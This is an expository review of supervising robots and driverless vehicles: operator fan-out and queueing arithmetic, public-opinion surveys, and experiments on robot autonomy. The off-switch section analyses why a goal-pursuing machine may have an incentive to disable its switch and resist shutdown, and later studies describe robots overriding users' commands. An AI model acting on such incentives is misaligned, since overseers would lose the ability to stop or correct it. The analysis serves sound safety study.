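Because the supervisor's time dominates the cost, companies want each worker to look after as many robots as possible. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots one person can operate effectively the *fan-out*. They calculate it from neglect tolerance (NT), which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction effort (IE), which is roughly how long the person needs to get it going again:

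fan-out = (NT + IE) / IE = NT / IE + 1

If a robot works for 30 minutes and then needs one minute of help, the formula gives a fan-out of 31, because the other 30 robots keep working while the worker helps one. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use neglect tolerance to determine how an operator can use the time that more autonomous robots free up, such as by managing a team of them.

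Neglect tolerance depends on the surroundings as well as the robot. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that follows a compass bearing until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. It stops sooner where there are more rocks. Its designer could raise its neglect tolerance just by making it drive more slowly, but that wouldn't help if the aim was to arrive quickly. Users who don't trust a robot also step in earlier, so they can supervise fewer robots than users who do, even if the robots are identical.

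Interaction effort includes choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and translating the plan into commands. Olsen and Goodrich think that understanding the situation probably limits fan-out the most, and that it becomes harder as the number of robots grows. Bainbridge also described supervisors who lacked an up-to-date picture, but a supervisor of several robots has to rebuild that picture each time he switches between them.

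The formula also leaves out the time a robot spends waiting for attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add it to the interaction time (WT is the waiting time):

fan-out = NT / (IE + WT) + 1

If each robot in the example waits two minutes for the worker, the estimate falls from 31 to 11. Cummings and Mitchell present their result as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not as a prediction.

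They tested the idea on twelve people, each supervising four simulated military drones. One group had a plain table of times and targets. At the other extreme, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Including the time drones spent waiting for the operator reduced the estimated fan-out by 36 percent in the version with the veto and by as much as 67 percent with other displays. Most of the waiting time, between 63 and 72 percent, came from operators failing to realise that a drone needed them, rather than from being busy with another one.

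One display warned of upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of drones that needed immediate help. Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages may not apply to other operators or tasks, but the experiment shows how a tool meant to help a supervisor can distract him.

Robots also wait because several need help at once. Take an invented fleet of twenty that each ask for help every 30 minutes, for one minute on average. The requests take up 20 minutes in every 30, or two thirds of one worker's time. If they arrive at random and some take longer than others, the standard formula for a queue with one server gives the average wait, where ρ is the share of the worker's time that requests fill:

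wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × average help time = (2/3) / (1/3) × 1 minute = 2 minutes

Although the worker is idle for a third of the time, the average robot waits twice as long as the help takes. The wait rises to four minutes when requests fill 80 percent of the worker's time and to nine minutes at 90 percent. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time, so a worker who is busy two thirds of the time is already close to that limit.

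If snow doubles the number of requests, the worker gets 40 minutes of work every 30 minutes, and in this model the queue grows without limit. The model assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however many robots are stuck. In a real fleet of twenty, a stopped robot would make no new requests, and at most nineteen could wait behind the one getting help. A version of the model that allows for this gives an average wait of about five minutes, with the worker busy 95 percent of the time and five or six robots standing still at any moment. A five-minute wait would let a meal go cold, and it could be dangerous if the robot had stopped in the middle of a crossing.

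A burst of requests can overwhelm a supervisor whose average workload is light. If ten of the robots meet the same closed road and call for help at the same time, the last one waits about nine minutes. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems (2024)* applies the same reasoning to cars. It cites Goodall's estimate that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. Goodall assumed that each car would need five minutes of help once every 397 hours, based on how often Waymo's test cars disengaged automatic driving in California in 2018. An emergency that produced 147,000 requests at once would leave almost eight for each operator, even if all of them were on duty.

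San Francisco had a smaller emergency of this kind in December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed the cars. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, and a spike in requests created a backlog that left some of them waiting long enough to add to the congestion. As part of its response, Waymo began giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively and depend less on human confirmation.

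Companies can plan for bursts of requests by hiring for the peak. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, study a system in which a car that predicts trouble sends a batch of simulated situations it might soon face to many remote workers, who answer at the same time. They choose the number of workers so that the chance of having too few stays below a set limit. They find that even with the technology of the time, a remote centre would need substantially fewer people than a fleet with a safety driver in every car. Batches also strongly affect how well such a centre performs, they find, so a company that staffed for the average number of requests would misjudge its needs.

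### The off-switch game

The models so far assume that a robot will wait or stop when a person wants it to. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch working. A machine that pursues a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable the switch, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive, because it cannot reach the goal while it is off.

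In the game, the robot can take an action without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is good for the human but is unsure what that is. Being switched off has a value of zero.

As an invented example, suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot defers to a human who always decides correctly, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does better by its own standard if it doesn't disable its off switch.

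Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the robot's incentive to defer as Δ:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the value of the action to the human, π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of that value, and E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The first term is the value of deferring, and the second is the value of the better of acting and switching off. If the human always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

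If the human in the example decides wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e. This falls to 2, the value of acting without asking, when e reaches 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong. The two probabilities match only because the possible gain and loss are equal. If the action instead has a 0.99 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.01 chance of being worth −500, acting is worth 4.9 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 14.9e, so deferring is better even when the human errs a third of the time. A mediocre supervisor can therefore be worth consulting about a rare disaster, provided he does no worse on the rare bad cases than on the ordinary ones. Bainbridge's argument gives reason to doubt that he would meet this condition.

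A more realistic human in the paper errs mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

In this formula, π′ measures how strongly the human's permission responds to the value of the action, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows when the robot is uncertain and the human is discerning. The second grows when the robot expects a large gain or loss and the human is likely to overrule it. If the human's choice does not depend on the value of the action, the first term is zero and deferring cannot beat the better alternative. For example, asking a worker who approves every request is worth exactly as much as acting without him.

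Uncertainty can make a robot defer to a human, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that more uncertainty than the evidence supports makes the robot less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game (2017)* describes a robot that has less reason to let itself be switched off if it is too certain and knows the human is irrational, but that asks so often it becomes inefficient if it is too uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game (2025)* finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

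The original off-switch game covers a single decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might have reason to disable the switch and learn more before deciding. Their result therefore doesn't guarantee that an uncertain robot will stay under control. The arithmetic is still useful for a delivery robot that doesn't reason about its off switch, because its designers face the same choice when they decide whether it should wait for approval at a kerb.

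### Whether more control is better

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They write that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) objects more broadly to the assumption that people should have as much control over machines as possible. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a car on a motorway obeys every spoken order. A passenger says "stop", the car stops in its lane, and other vehicles crash into it.

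The example is a good argument against instant obedience, but it doesn't show that the car would be safer without human control. A designer could have the car treat "stop" as a request to pull over at the first safe place. The passenger would have less direct control over the car's movements but would still decide whether the journey continued.

Nyholm also points out that control has several parts. A person may control a machine to the extent that it follows their wishes, and that they understand it, can monitor it, and can intervene in what it does or change it. Different people can hold different parts, so adding a second remote worker would increase human control over a delivery robot without giving any to the pedestrian in its path.

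Most of Nyholm's paper is about ethics rather than safety. He argues that wanting complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a person is troubling, because it represents one person controlling another. He doubts that robots will become persons and recommends against making them humanlike without a strong reason. His argument has little relevance to a wheeled cool box, but it could matter for humanoid robots in homes.

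He also argues that people value some kinds of control for their own sake. His main example is self-control, and he suggests that control over a machine can be an extension of it when the machine carries out a person's own goals. Someone might therefore want a human in charge of a robot without fearing the robot or believing that the human makes it safer. Researchers cannot distinguish this wish from fear if they ask people only whether they prefer human control.

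## Surveys of fear of unsupervised machines

Most polls ask only whether people would ride in a driverless car, so the results don't show whether people are uneasy about the missing supervisor, distrust the software, or are concerned for taxi drivers. A very large European survey came closer to separating these reasons by asking about the same vehicle with and without a person in charge.

### The same vehicle with less supervision

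In September 2019, interviewers for Eurobarometer, the European Commission's series of opinion surveys, questioned 27,565 people in their homes across 28 countries. They described automated vehicles as vehicles that drive themselves without needing a human user to intervene, and showed pictures of a shuttle bus, a car and a truck. They then asked how comfortable people would feel travelling in a fully automated vehicle under three conditions. Kaszas and Roberts (2022) analysed the answers in *Comfort with varying levels of human supervision in self-driving cars*.

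| Who supervises | Totally or fairly comfortable | Not at all comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| A human operator in the vehicle | 70% | 13% |
| A human operator at a distance | 37% | 29% |
| Nobody | 22% | 49% |

This is good evidence that people mind unsupervised operation itself, since the question changes only the supervision. But of the 48-point drop in comfort, 33 points come when the operator leaves the vehicle and supervises remotely, and only another 15 when the remote operator is removed too.

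The survey didn't ask for reasons. People may think that a remote operator supervises badly, because the connection could fail or the operator could be looking at another vehicle. They may also want someone on board for reasons unrelated to driving. An attendant can deal with a drunk passenger or help people out of a smoky tunnel, which was the Ministry of Transport's concern about the Aldwych shuttle in 1935. Whatever the reasons, a company that moves its supervisors to a distant office probably loses most of the reassurance they provided.

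Every respondent answered all three questions, so the contrast was obvious, and some may have made their answers differ because the questions seemed to call for it. Hardly any respondents could have been speaking from experience, since the interviewers said that such vehicles were still a few years away.

Some respondents preferred less supervision. Romania, Hungary and Poland accounted for 24 percent of them but only 11 percent of the whole sample. Kaszas and Roberts suggest that people in some of these countries trust each other less, which would lead them to distrust a human operator too. Some Americans seem to think similarly. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a poll of 1,112 adult citizens, 29 percent said that a lower risk of being harmed by a human driver was an advantage of driverless taxis.

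Supervision also mattered more to women than to men. With an operator on board, a man's odds of giving a more comfortable answer were about 12 percent higher than a comparable woman's, and with no supervision they were 73 percent higher. People who had recently heard about self-driving vehicles were more comfortable than others if an operator was on board, but not if nobody was supervising, which suggests that publicity alone may not persuade passengers to accept unsupervised vehicles.

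YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology*, published in November 2026, reports that most Londoners are comfortable with self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board.

Survey questions about robotic surgery tend to omit the surgeon. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026), some 42,000 adults in 29 countries rated from 0 to 10 how comfortable they would be "having a medical operation performed by a robot". About half answered between 0 and 3. Surgeons control most of the surgical robots in use, but the question omits this, so some people may have pictured a surgeon at a console and others a machine working alone. The survey therefore doesn't measure how much a surgeon's involvement would affect people's comfort.

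### Whether the fear is fading

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has asked people for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (Automotive Fleet, 2016) reports that three in four drivers said yes, and *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) gives 78 percent for the following year. The share fell to 63 percent in late 2017 and rose to 73 percent by the next spring, according to *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (Insurance Journal, 2018).

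Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* reports a similar swing, from 55 percent in 2022 to 68 percent in 2023 and 66 percent in 2024. In 2025 AAA put the figure at six in ten, while 13 percent said they would trust the car, up from 9 percent a year earlier.

In AAA's surveys, the share of people afraid of self-driving cars fell by about 15 points between 2016 and 2025. It also changed by 10 points or more within about a year three times, and two of those changes were increases. The cars can't have become much worse between late 2017 and the spring of 2018, so news about accidents is a likelier cause of the increase in that period. AAA mentioned well-publicised incidents when it released the 2024 figures.

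AAA's question doesn't include a version with a human supervisor, but its polls also cover driving aids. In the 2025 survey, FI Magazine reports, 64 percent of drivers wanted automatic emergency braking in their next car and 59 percent wanted lane-keeping assistance, while 53 percent would not hail a robotaxi. Emergency braking acts without the driver's approval, so the drivers who want it apparently don't object to a machine that acts by itself as long as they are still at the wheel. The comparison is loose, though, because a brake does far less than a robotaxi and so gives people less to worry about.

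Other American polls suggest that attitudes softened in 2026. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) found 26 percent of Americans enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars in March 2025. YouGov found 25 percent that September and 32 percent in May 2026. British attitudes seem not to have changed. In 2021, 73 percent of Britons told YouGov that they would be uncomfortable as passengers in a self-driving car. In November 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* again found 73 percent uneasy, the highest share of any country in the study, though the question's wording may have differed between the two surveys.

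Europeans are much calmer about robots at work. Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) surveyed 26,415 people in the 27 EU countries in April and May 2024. Sixty-two percent had a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace, one point more than in 2017. The share ranged from 86 percent in Denmark to 48 percent in Greece and Portugal. Agreement that robots and AI steal people's jobs fell by six points, to 66 percent. The wording changed between the two surveys, so a change of one or two points is not meaningful.

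The 2024 questionnaire described robots as "often" working with a human, and gave the example of a robot that performs surgery with a surgeon. Respondents were therefore judging something closer to a partially automatic machine than to an unsupervised one, which may partly explain why they seemed so much less worried than the drivers AAA surveyed.

Eighty-four percent also agreed that robots and AI need careful management, four points fewer than in 2017, but that could mean a supervisor, an inspector or a law. A question about workplace rules addressed human control more directly, and 74 percent thought it important to prohibit fully automated decision-making. However, Eurobarometer asked about five rules, and between 72 and 82 percent thought each one important. The ban came fourth, behind privacy, consultation of workers and transparency, so people seem to have approved of safeguards in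 general.

### People who have ridden

In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala report from a survey of 8,567 people that about 7 percent of American adults had ridden in a self-driving car by early 2026. Of those riders, 72 percent said they would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21 percent of everyone else.

Lower fear among riders doesn't show that riding reduces fear, because people choose whether to ride, and those who are frightened mostly don't. Riders also differ from the rest of the country in other ways. Eighteen percent of people with graduate degrees had ridden, against 3 percent of those with some college or an associate degree, and adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 65. To isolate the effect of the ride, researchers would have to question the same people before and after it.

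Making driverless rides available doesn't seem to be enough to win people's trust. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, 5 percent of 1,280 residents surveyed had recently used a driverless ride service, and most remained sceptical of its safety, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four people wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and riders wanted this as much as people who had never ridden. Riders are far less afraid, so if the wish for control were only a symptom of fear, it should be weaker among them. The result fits Nyholm's suggestion that people value some kinds of control for their own sake. Another possible explanation is that almost anyone will agree to an extra safeguard "if something goes wrong", whatever they feel about the car. The question was also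 about taking control oneself, and a worker in a remote office doesn't give riders that ability.

### What people say troubles them

In May 2026, YouGov asked Americans to select the disadvantages of a driverless taxi compared with one that has a driver. Technical malfunctions and job losses tied at 59 percent, followed by difficulty with unexpected situations (53 percent) and the lack of human assistance (49 percent). Londoners gave similar answers in a Greater London Authority poll of 1,053 people that June. Their most common concerns were how the vehicles would respond to emergencies and other unexpected situations (48 percent), road danger (41 percent) and technical failure (39 percent).

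Most of these are doubts about whether the machine can do the job. A good supervisor would help with several of them, but so would a better machine. The YouGov poll hints that a better machine may matter more. Asked which is safer to ride in today, 65 percent chose a car driven by an average person and 7 percent a driverless car. Asked about fifty years from now, they split 34 to 30. Someone who objected to an empty driver's seat on principle would have little reason to answer differently about 2076. However, the question was about safety, and a person might feel uneasy even in a car they considered safe.

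Few polls offer loss of control as an answer, but a British survey in October 2025 did. GB News' *Motorists back away from self-driving cars* reports that some people were most concerned about the lack of human control. Feedbagel's *UK survey finds 66% oppose driverless cars*, an automated summary of the same survey, puts their share at 17 percent, compared with 18 percent for technical failures and 24 percent for safety. The rest were most concerned about hacking, liability, ethical dilemmas or cost.

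Those seven shares add up to 100, so each person seems to have picked one worry from a list. The list didn't include job losses, so the poll can't show how that fear ranks against the others. Yet job losses are Britons' biggest fear about driverless cars, according to Jervis (2026) in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*.

Three researchers at Finnish universities asked people who had worked with physical robots, such as packaging, laboratory and logistics machines, to describe in their own words what they feared about working with robots in the future. They analysed 391 answers, mostly from Britain and the United States, and sorted the fears into nine main groups. An answer could belong to more than one group.

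| Fear | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Job loss and changed roles | 165 |
| Unreliability, including unnoticed mistakes | 94 |
| Safety, including hacking and privacy | 61 |
| Ethics and poor automated decisions | 45 |
| Loss of human contact and team spirit | 44 |
| Extra work and costs | 33 |
| Lost skills and self-worth | 31 |
| Robot takeover | 31 |
| War and weapons | 5 |

Another 65 people reported no fears. Takeover is the listed fear closest to losing control, but people mentioned job loss more than five times as often and unreliability three times as often. The takeover group of 31 also includes people who meant that robots would take over the world of work, so it overstates the fear of losing control.

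A broader definition of "loss of control" would also include some of the fears about bad decisions and mistakes that nobody notices. Several people worried that a robot could go wrong for a long time before anyone found out, which is a concern about supervision and the supervisor's competence. Others disliked the idea of supervising, including one who described having to babysit the robot.

The researchers warn against generalising from the counts. One of them did most of the sorting, the participants came from an online panel, and the question asked what fears people had rather than whether they had any. The question was also about their jobs, which probably brought job loss to mind. But the participants had worked beside the machines, and their greatest fear was losing their own jobs.

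### Stated fear and actual use

In October 2025, 85 percent of 1,000 British adults told YouGov they would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one at the same price and convenience. Fifty-nine percent would not feel comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances. Holding price and convenience equal helps isolate the effect of the driver, but it also removes the main reasons people might have for choosing the machine. Half the respondents in The Harris Poll UK's *UK consumers don’t fully trust driverless taxis but would still use them* expected lower fares, and 37 percent liked the idea of fewer awkward conversations. As the title indicates, people can say they would use a service that makes them uncomfortable.

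People can also use an automatic machine without thinking of it as automatic. In a survey by the law firm Kennedys, only 31 percent of British respondents were comfortable with autonomous trains, which surprised the firm because the Victoria line has used the technology since the 1960s. The line is a poor example of an autonomous railway, since it has always had an operator in the cab. But passengers who see the operator may not know that a computer is driving, so their answers about "autonomous trains" may have little to do with whether they board one.

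Many people also know little about the services they are judging. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 40 percent of Americans weren't sure whether driverless taxis were available in their state. Presumably even fewer know whether anyone watches the taxis remotely, so people asked about a "driverless" car have to guess how much supervision it has.

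## Experiments on control and how people feel about robots

Experimenters can test people's reasons more directly than pollsters can. They show randomly chosen groups slightly different robots, or the same robot with different descriptions. If the groups react differently, that difference in the robot or its description is the likely cause. But few experiments change only how closely the robot is supervised. In many, the more autonomous robot also disobeys, gives orders or seems cleverer.

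Few of the experiments measure fear directly. Most measure trust, liking, perceived threat or the sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing an action and its results. Trust and the sense of agency can differ, because someone can trust a robot and still feel that it has taken over.

### Robots that disobey

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. According to *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023), a survey of research on robot security, 176 people took part through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

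The viewers who believed the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as a greater threat, both to people's jobs, resources and safety and to what makes humans distinctive. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research. A further analysis suggested that feeling threatened explained the more negative attitudes, and that the threat to jobs, resources and safety often mattered more than the threat to human identity.

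These results may not show that people fear autonomous machines, because the experiment varied autonomy and disobedience together. The two are separate, since a robot can obey orders while unsupervised or refuse them while closely supervised. The viewers may have been reacting to the idea of a robot that ignores people, and might have been calm about an obedient one that worked without supervision.

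Participants may also have assumed that the autonomous robots were more capable. In a related experiment, Livingstone, Bartneck and colleagues found that people considered robots significantly more threatening after watching a humanlike robot that could supposedly outperform humans. A video can therefore make robots seem threatening by making them look like strong competitors.

People sometimes trust a robot more when it disobeys. In an experiment reported in *When Robots Say No* (2025), participants read short scenarios in which someone gives a robot an unsafe command, and rated their trust in the robot on a seven-point scale. A robot that obeyed scored 2.84. One that refused out of concern for the people who might get hurt scored 6.11, and one that refused and proposed a safer alternative scored 6.20. The scenarios made the danger plain, so they were an easy case for refusal, but the obedient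 robot's much lower score suggests that people don't find disobedience frightening in itself.

Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust*, used four online games to test disobedience with lower stakes. The player chose a box for a robot character to collect, with each box worth a certain number of points. Some robots could ignore the choice. A "helpful" robot did so to get the player a better result, while a "same-outcome" robot disobeyed but got the same result the player's choice would have. Afterwards the researchers measured trust with a separate game. In games of this kind, players typically decide how much to give a partner who may give nothing back.

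Players generally trusted the helpful robot more than the same-outcome one, except when it was unreliable at avoiding losses. But they were divided over how cooperative the helpful robot was, and their ratings formed two clusters. A designer who relied on the average rating could therefore miss customers who resent being overruled for their own good.

### The same robot with a different description

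A cleaner test keeps the robot's behaviour the same and changes only what people believe about who controls it. Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues (2026) did this with Pepper, a humanoid robot, in *Effects of perceived robot autonomy and personal differences*. Some participants believed that Pepper was autonomous, and others that a person was controlling it remotely. This belief affected how sincere they thought the robot was, but had no significant effect on other aspects of trust. Participants' existing attitudes to robots were associated with how much they trusted Pepper. *Agency Effects on Robot Trust in Different Age Groups* (2024) also reported, as a preliminary result, no difference in trust when researchers led people to think a robot was autonomous, though age differences complicated the comparison.

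These results are only weak evidence against the claim that people fear unsupervised operation itself. People who meet a robot in a university laboratory presumably assume that a researcher will step in if anything goes wrong, even if the researcher has told them the robot is autonomous. Pepper can also do little harm compared with a car.

Small experiments can also miss real differences. In Eurobarometer, 37 percent of respondents were comfortable when there was remote supervision and 22 percent when there was none. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that large, an experiment would need about 140 people in each of two groups. With 50 in each, the chance would be only about 40 percent.

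One experiment in virtual reality did find that a description could make people uneasy. Digital Trends reports that Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler had 92 people watch the same scene of two digital characters making small talk. They told four groups different things about whether people or a computer controlled the characters and whether the conversation was scripted. Participants felt uneasy about characters they considered relatively intelligent. The characters' appearance and behaviour can't explain the differences between the groups, because everyone watched the same scene. But the characters were only chatting to each other, so the unease was probably about machines having minds rather than about what an unsupervised machine might do.

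A robot's looks and autonomy may also reinforce each other. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on unsettlingly humanlike machines, describes a 2023 experiment in which 369 people watched videos of café robots. The robots looked like machinery, like humanoids or like close copies of people, and either did limited tasks under human supervision or worked fully autonomously. Viewers reacted worst to robots that were both very humanlike and very autonomous, and were less willing to use them. The experimenters measured whether viewers felt that the robot threatened their existence, and interpreted the reaction as a response to a threat to human identity. Unusually, this experiment mentioned supervision, but the supervised robots also did fewer tasks, so the results can't show which difference people cared about.

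Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Robocalypse?*, expected autonomy to make people's feelings about robots more mixed rather than simply worse. They recruited 200 students at Bielefeld University in Germany and analysed answers from the 163 who passed both attention checks. The students read about VIVA, a home robot that existed only as a concept and pictures. In one version VIVA moved, planned activities and recharged itself on command, and in the other it did so at its own discretion. Each student also read a short scene. In one scene, the less autonomous VIVA waits for its name and plays music when ordered to. In the other, the more autonomous VIVA suggests music and plays it once the user agrees.

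Students who read about the more autonomous robot reported slightly more inner conflict, averaging 4.27 against 3.96 on a seven-point scale. Stapels and Eyssel report that this difference was significant, but not after they controlled for technology commitment, meaning how readily people take to new technology and how competent they feel with it. Even the first result is doubtful, because their test seems to have combined the effects of autonomy and technology commitment. Based on the published averages and spreads, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9 percent of the time if the two groups were about the same size.

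The students trusted the more autonomous robot no less than the other one, and they liked it more (5.18 against 4.76). But they hardly noticed the difference, rating the robot's autonomy 4.55 in one group and 4.18 in the other. This isn't surprising, since the "autonomous" VIVA asks permission before it plays a song. A human is still in the loop in that scene, so we can learn little from the experiment about unsupervised machines.

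The students' written answers are more informative. They mentioned worries about privacy and data security 143 times, about becoming dependent on the robot 81 times, and about technical trouble 77 times. They mentioned threats such as the robot "becoming autonomous" 22 times. Only 43 of the 163 wanted to live with VIVA, and the description of its autonomy made no difference.

People who work with automated systems may even prefer more autonomous ones. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites a review of 24 studies of trust in teams of people and automated agents, which found that greater autonomy increased trust. Unlike a passer-by on the pavement, a team member depends on the machine's work and so has a reason to want one that needs little supervision.

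### Feeling in control

People may dislike an autonomous robot only when its autonomy makes them feel powerless. Two researchers at TU Wien, a university in Vienna, tested this idea in 2020. They recruited 102 people and analysed data from 92, excluding one outlier and nine people who had not perceived the robot's autonomy as intended.

Participants watched a video of a worker and a robot arm assembling a kitchen mixer, and imagined themselves as the worker. In one version the worker decided the order of the steps and the robot waited for commands. In the other the robot decided the order and told the worker what to do, and the worker could only veto its decisions.

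The researchers compared the groups on four scales. On a general rating of the robot from 1 to 8, where a higher score is less favourable, the robot that gave orders scored 3.37 and the one that took them 2.88. The other three scales, each from 1 to 5, measured negative attitudes to interacting with robots, to their influence on society and to emotions when dealing with them. None of these three showed a significant difference, and on two of them the robot that gave orders had the slightly better score. If the four tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about 19 percent of the time, so the one significant difference is weak evidence.

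The pattern became clearer when the researchers accounted for how much control people felt they would have. Among those who felt little control, the more agency they attributed to the robot, the more negatively they viewed it, interacting with robots, and robots' influence on society. People who felt more in control didn't show this link. This is what we would expect if feeling in control relieved the fear.

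However, the researchers measured perceived control rather than assigning it. Someone who already dislikes robots may feel less in control beside one because of that dislike. The robot with more agency also gave the worker orders, which many people would object to even from a human colleague. A robot that chose its own steps but gave no orders might have bothered workers less.

Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019), in *Stay back, clever thing!*, link aversion to autonomous technology to concerns about both situational control (control over what is happening at the moment) and human uniqueness. They used path analysis, a statistical method that checks whether data fit a proposed chain of causes. A good fit supports the proposed chain, but a different chain can sometimes fit the same data. A stop button would address only the concern about control, so the concern about human uniqueness would need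 a different remedy.

The box-collecting games gave less clear results. Woźniak and colleagues conclude that trust was unrelated to perceived control. Their *Supplementary Materials S3* list 14 correlations between trust and perceived control, one for each robot in each game. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Only two were statistically significant, at 0.46 and 0.36, both for the same-outcome robot, which disobeyed without getting the player a better outcome.

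"Unrelated" may be slightly too strong, though. Eleven of the 14 correlations were positive, and the average of all 14 was about 0.16. The published significance levels imply about 40 players per game, and with so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be significant. A weak link between control and trust would therefore usually go undetected. The results are still evidence against a strong link, at least in a game where a bad decision loses the player only points.

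How much control players felt they had also depended on which other robots they met. In the first two games, which included a fully obedient robot and one that acted at random, players felt more in control of the same-outcome robot than of the helpful one. In the last two games, which had neither the obedient nor the random robot, they felt more in control of the helpful one. So people's ratings of how much control a robot allows may depend as much on the robots they compare it with as on the robot itself.

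*Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) found a more consistent benefit. It compared four arrangements that differed in user control, how openly the robot explained its handling of information, and whether the robot took the initiative.

| User control | Transparency | Robot takes the initiative | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | Yes | 4.81 |
| Yes | Low | No | 4.46 |
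| No | High | No | 4.10 |
| No | Low | Yes | 3.96 |

On average, trust was 0.6 points higher in the two arrangements with user control than in the two without. The corresponding differences were about 0.25 points for transparency and 0.1 for initiative. Because the study tested only four of the eight possible combinations, it can't fully separate the effect of control from the joint effect of transparency and initiative. It was also about privacy, so users probably had control over personal information rather than the robot's movements. Still, trust in a robot that took the initiative was highest when people also had control and knew what it was doing.

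The best-known evidence that a little control makes people more willing to use automation comes from forecasting rather than robotics. In 2018, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in which people could earn money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People were much more willing to use the algorithm if they could adjust its answers. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, so they seemed to want some control rather than a lot of it. They also forecast better, because being able to adjust the algorithm's answers led them to use it.

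The findings about forecasters may not show that a small amount of control is enough to reassure people about robots. The forecasters made their own adjustments, unlike a passenger who depends on a remote operator. A small adjustment to a forecast can also do only limited damage, while a brief intervention in a moving machine can cause an accident.

At least one company has accepted this risk to gain trust. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five professionals from different space robotics companies in November 2023. One said their company let people abort the system's operations to increase trust in it, although an abort at the wrong time could make the situation more dangerous. Another had given astronauts a role the system didn't need, so that they would feel involved during a long mission. Five interviews are too few to show how common such decisions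 are, but they show that designers sometimes add human control for the sake of people's feelings, knowing it may not improve safety. The engineers who built the early undersea arms and automatic trains left no comparable statements.

### Who has the control

A human operator may add little to the owner's sense of control if the operator is a stranger. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four versions of Stretch, a one-armed household robot. The first was fully autonomous and could start chores without an order. The second learned chores from the user's demonstrations. A professional operator steered the third from a distance, and the user steered the fourth.

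For each version, participants answered six questions on matters such as control, decision-making and responsibility, on a scale from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the answers. It starts from 3.365 points for the robot that the user steers, and adjusts the score as follows:

- if the robot acts autonomously, subtract 0.865;
- if a third party (the manufacturer or an operator) programs or steers it, subtract 1.996;
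- if both are true, add back 0.980.

This gives a predicted sense of agency for each robot:

| Robot | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
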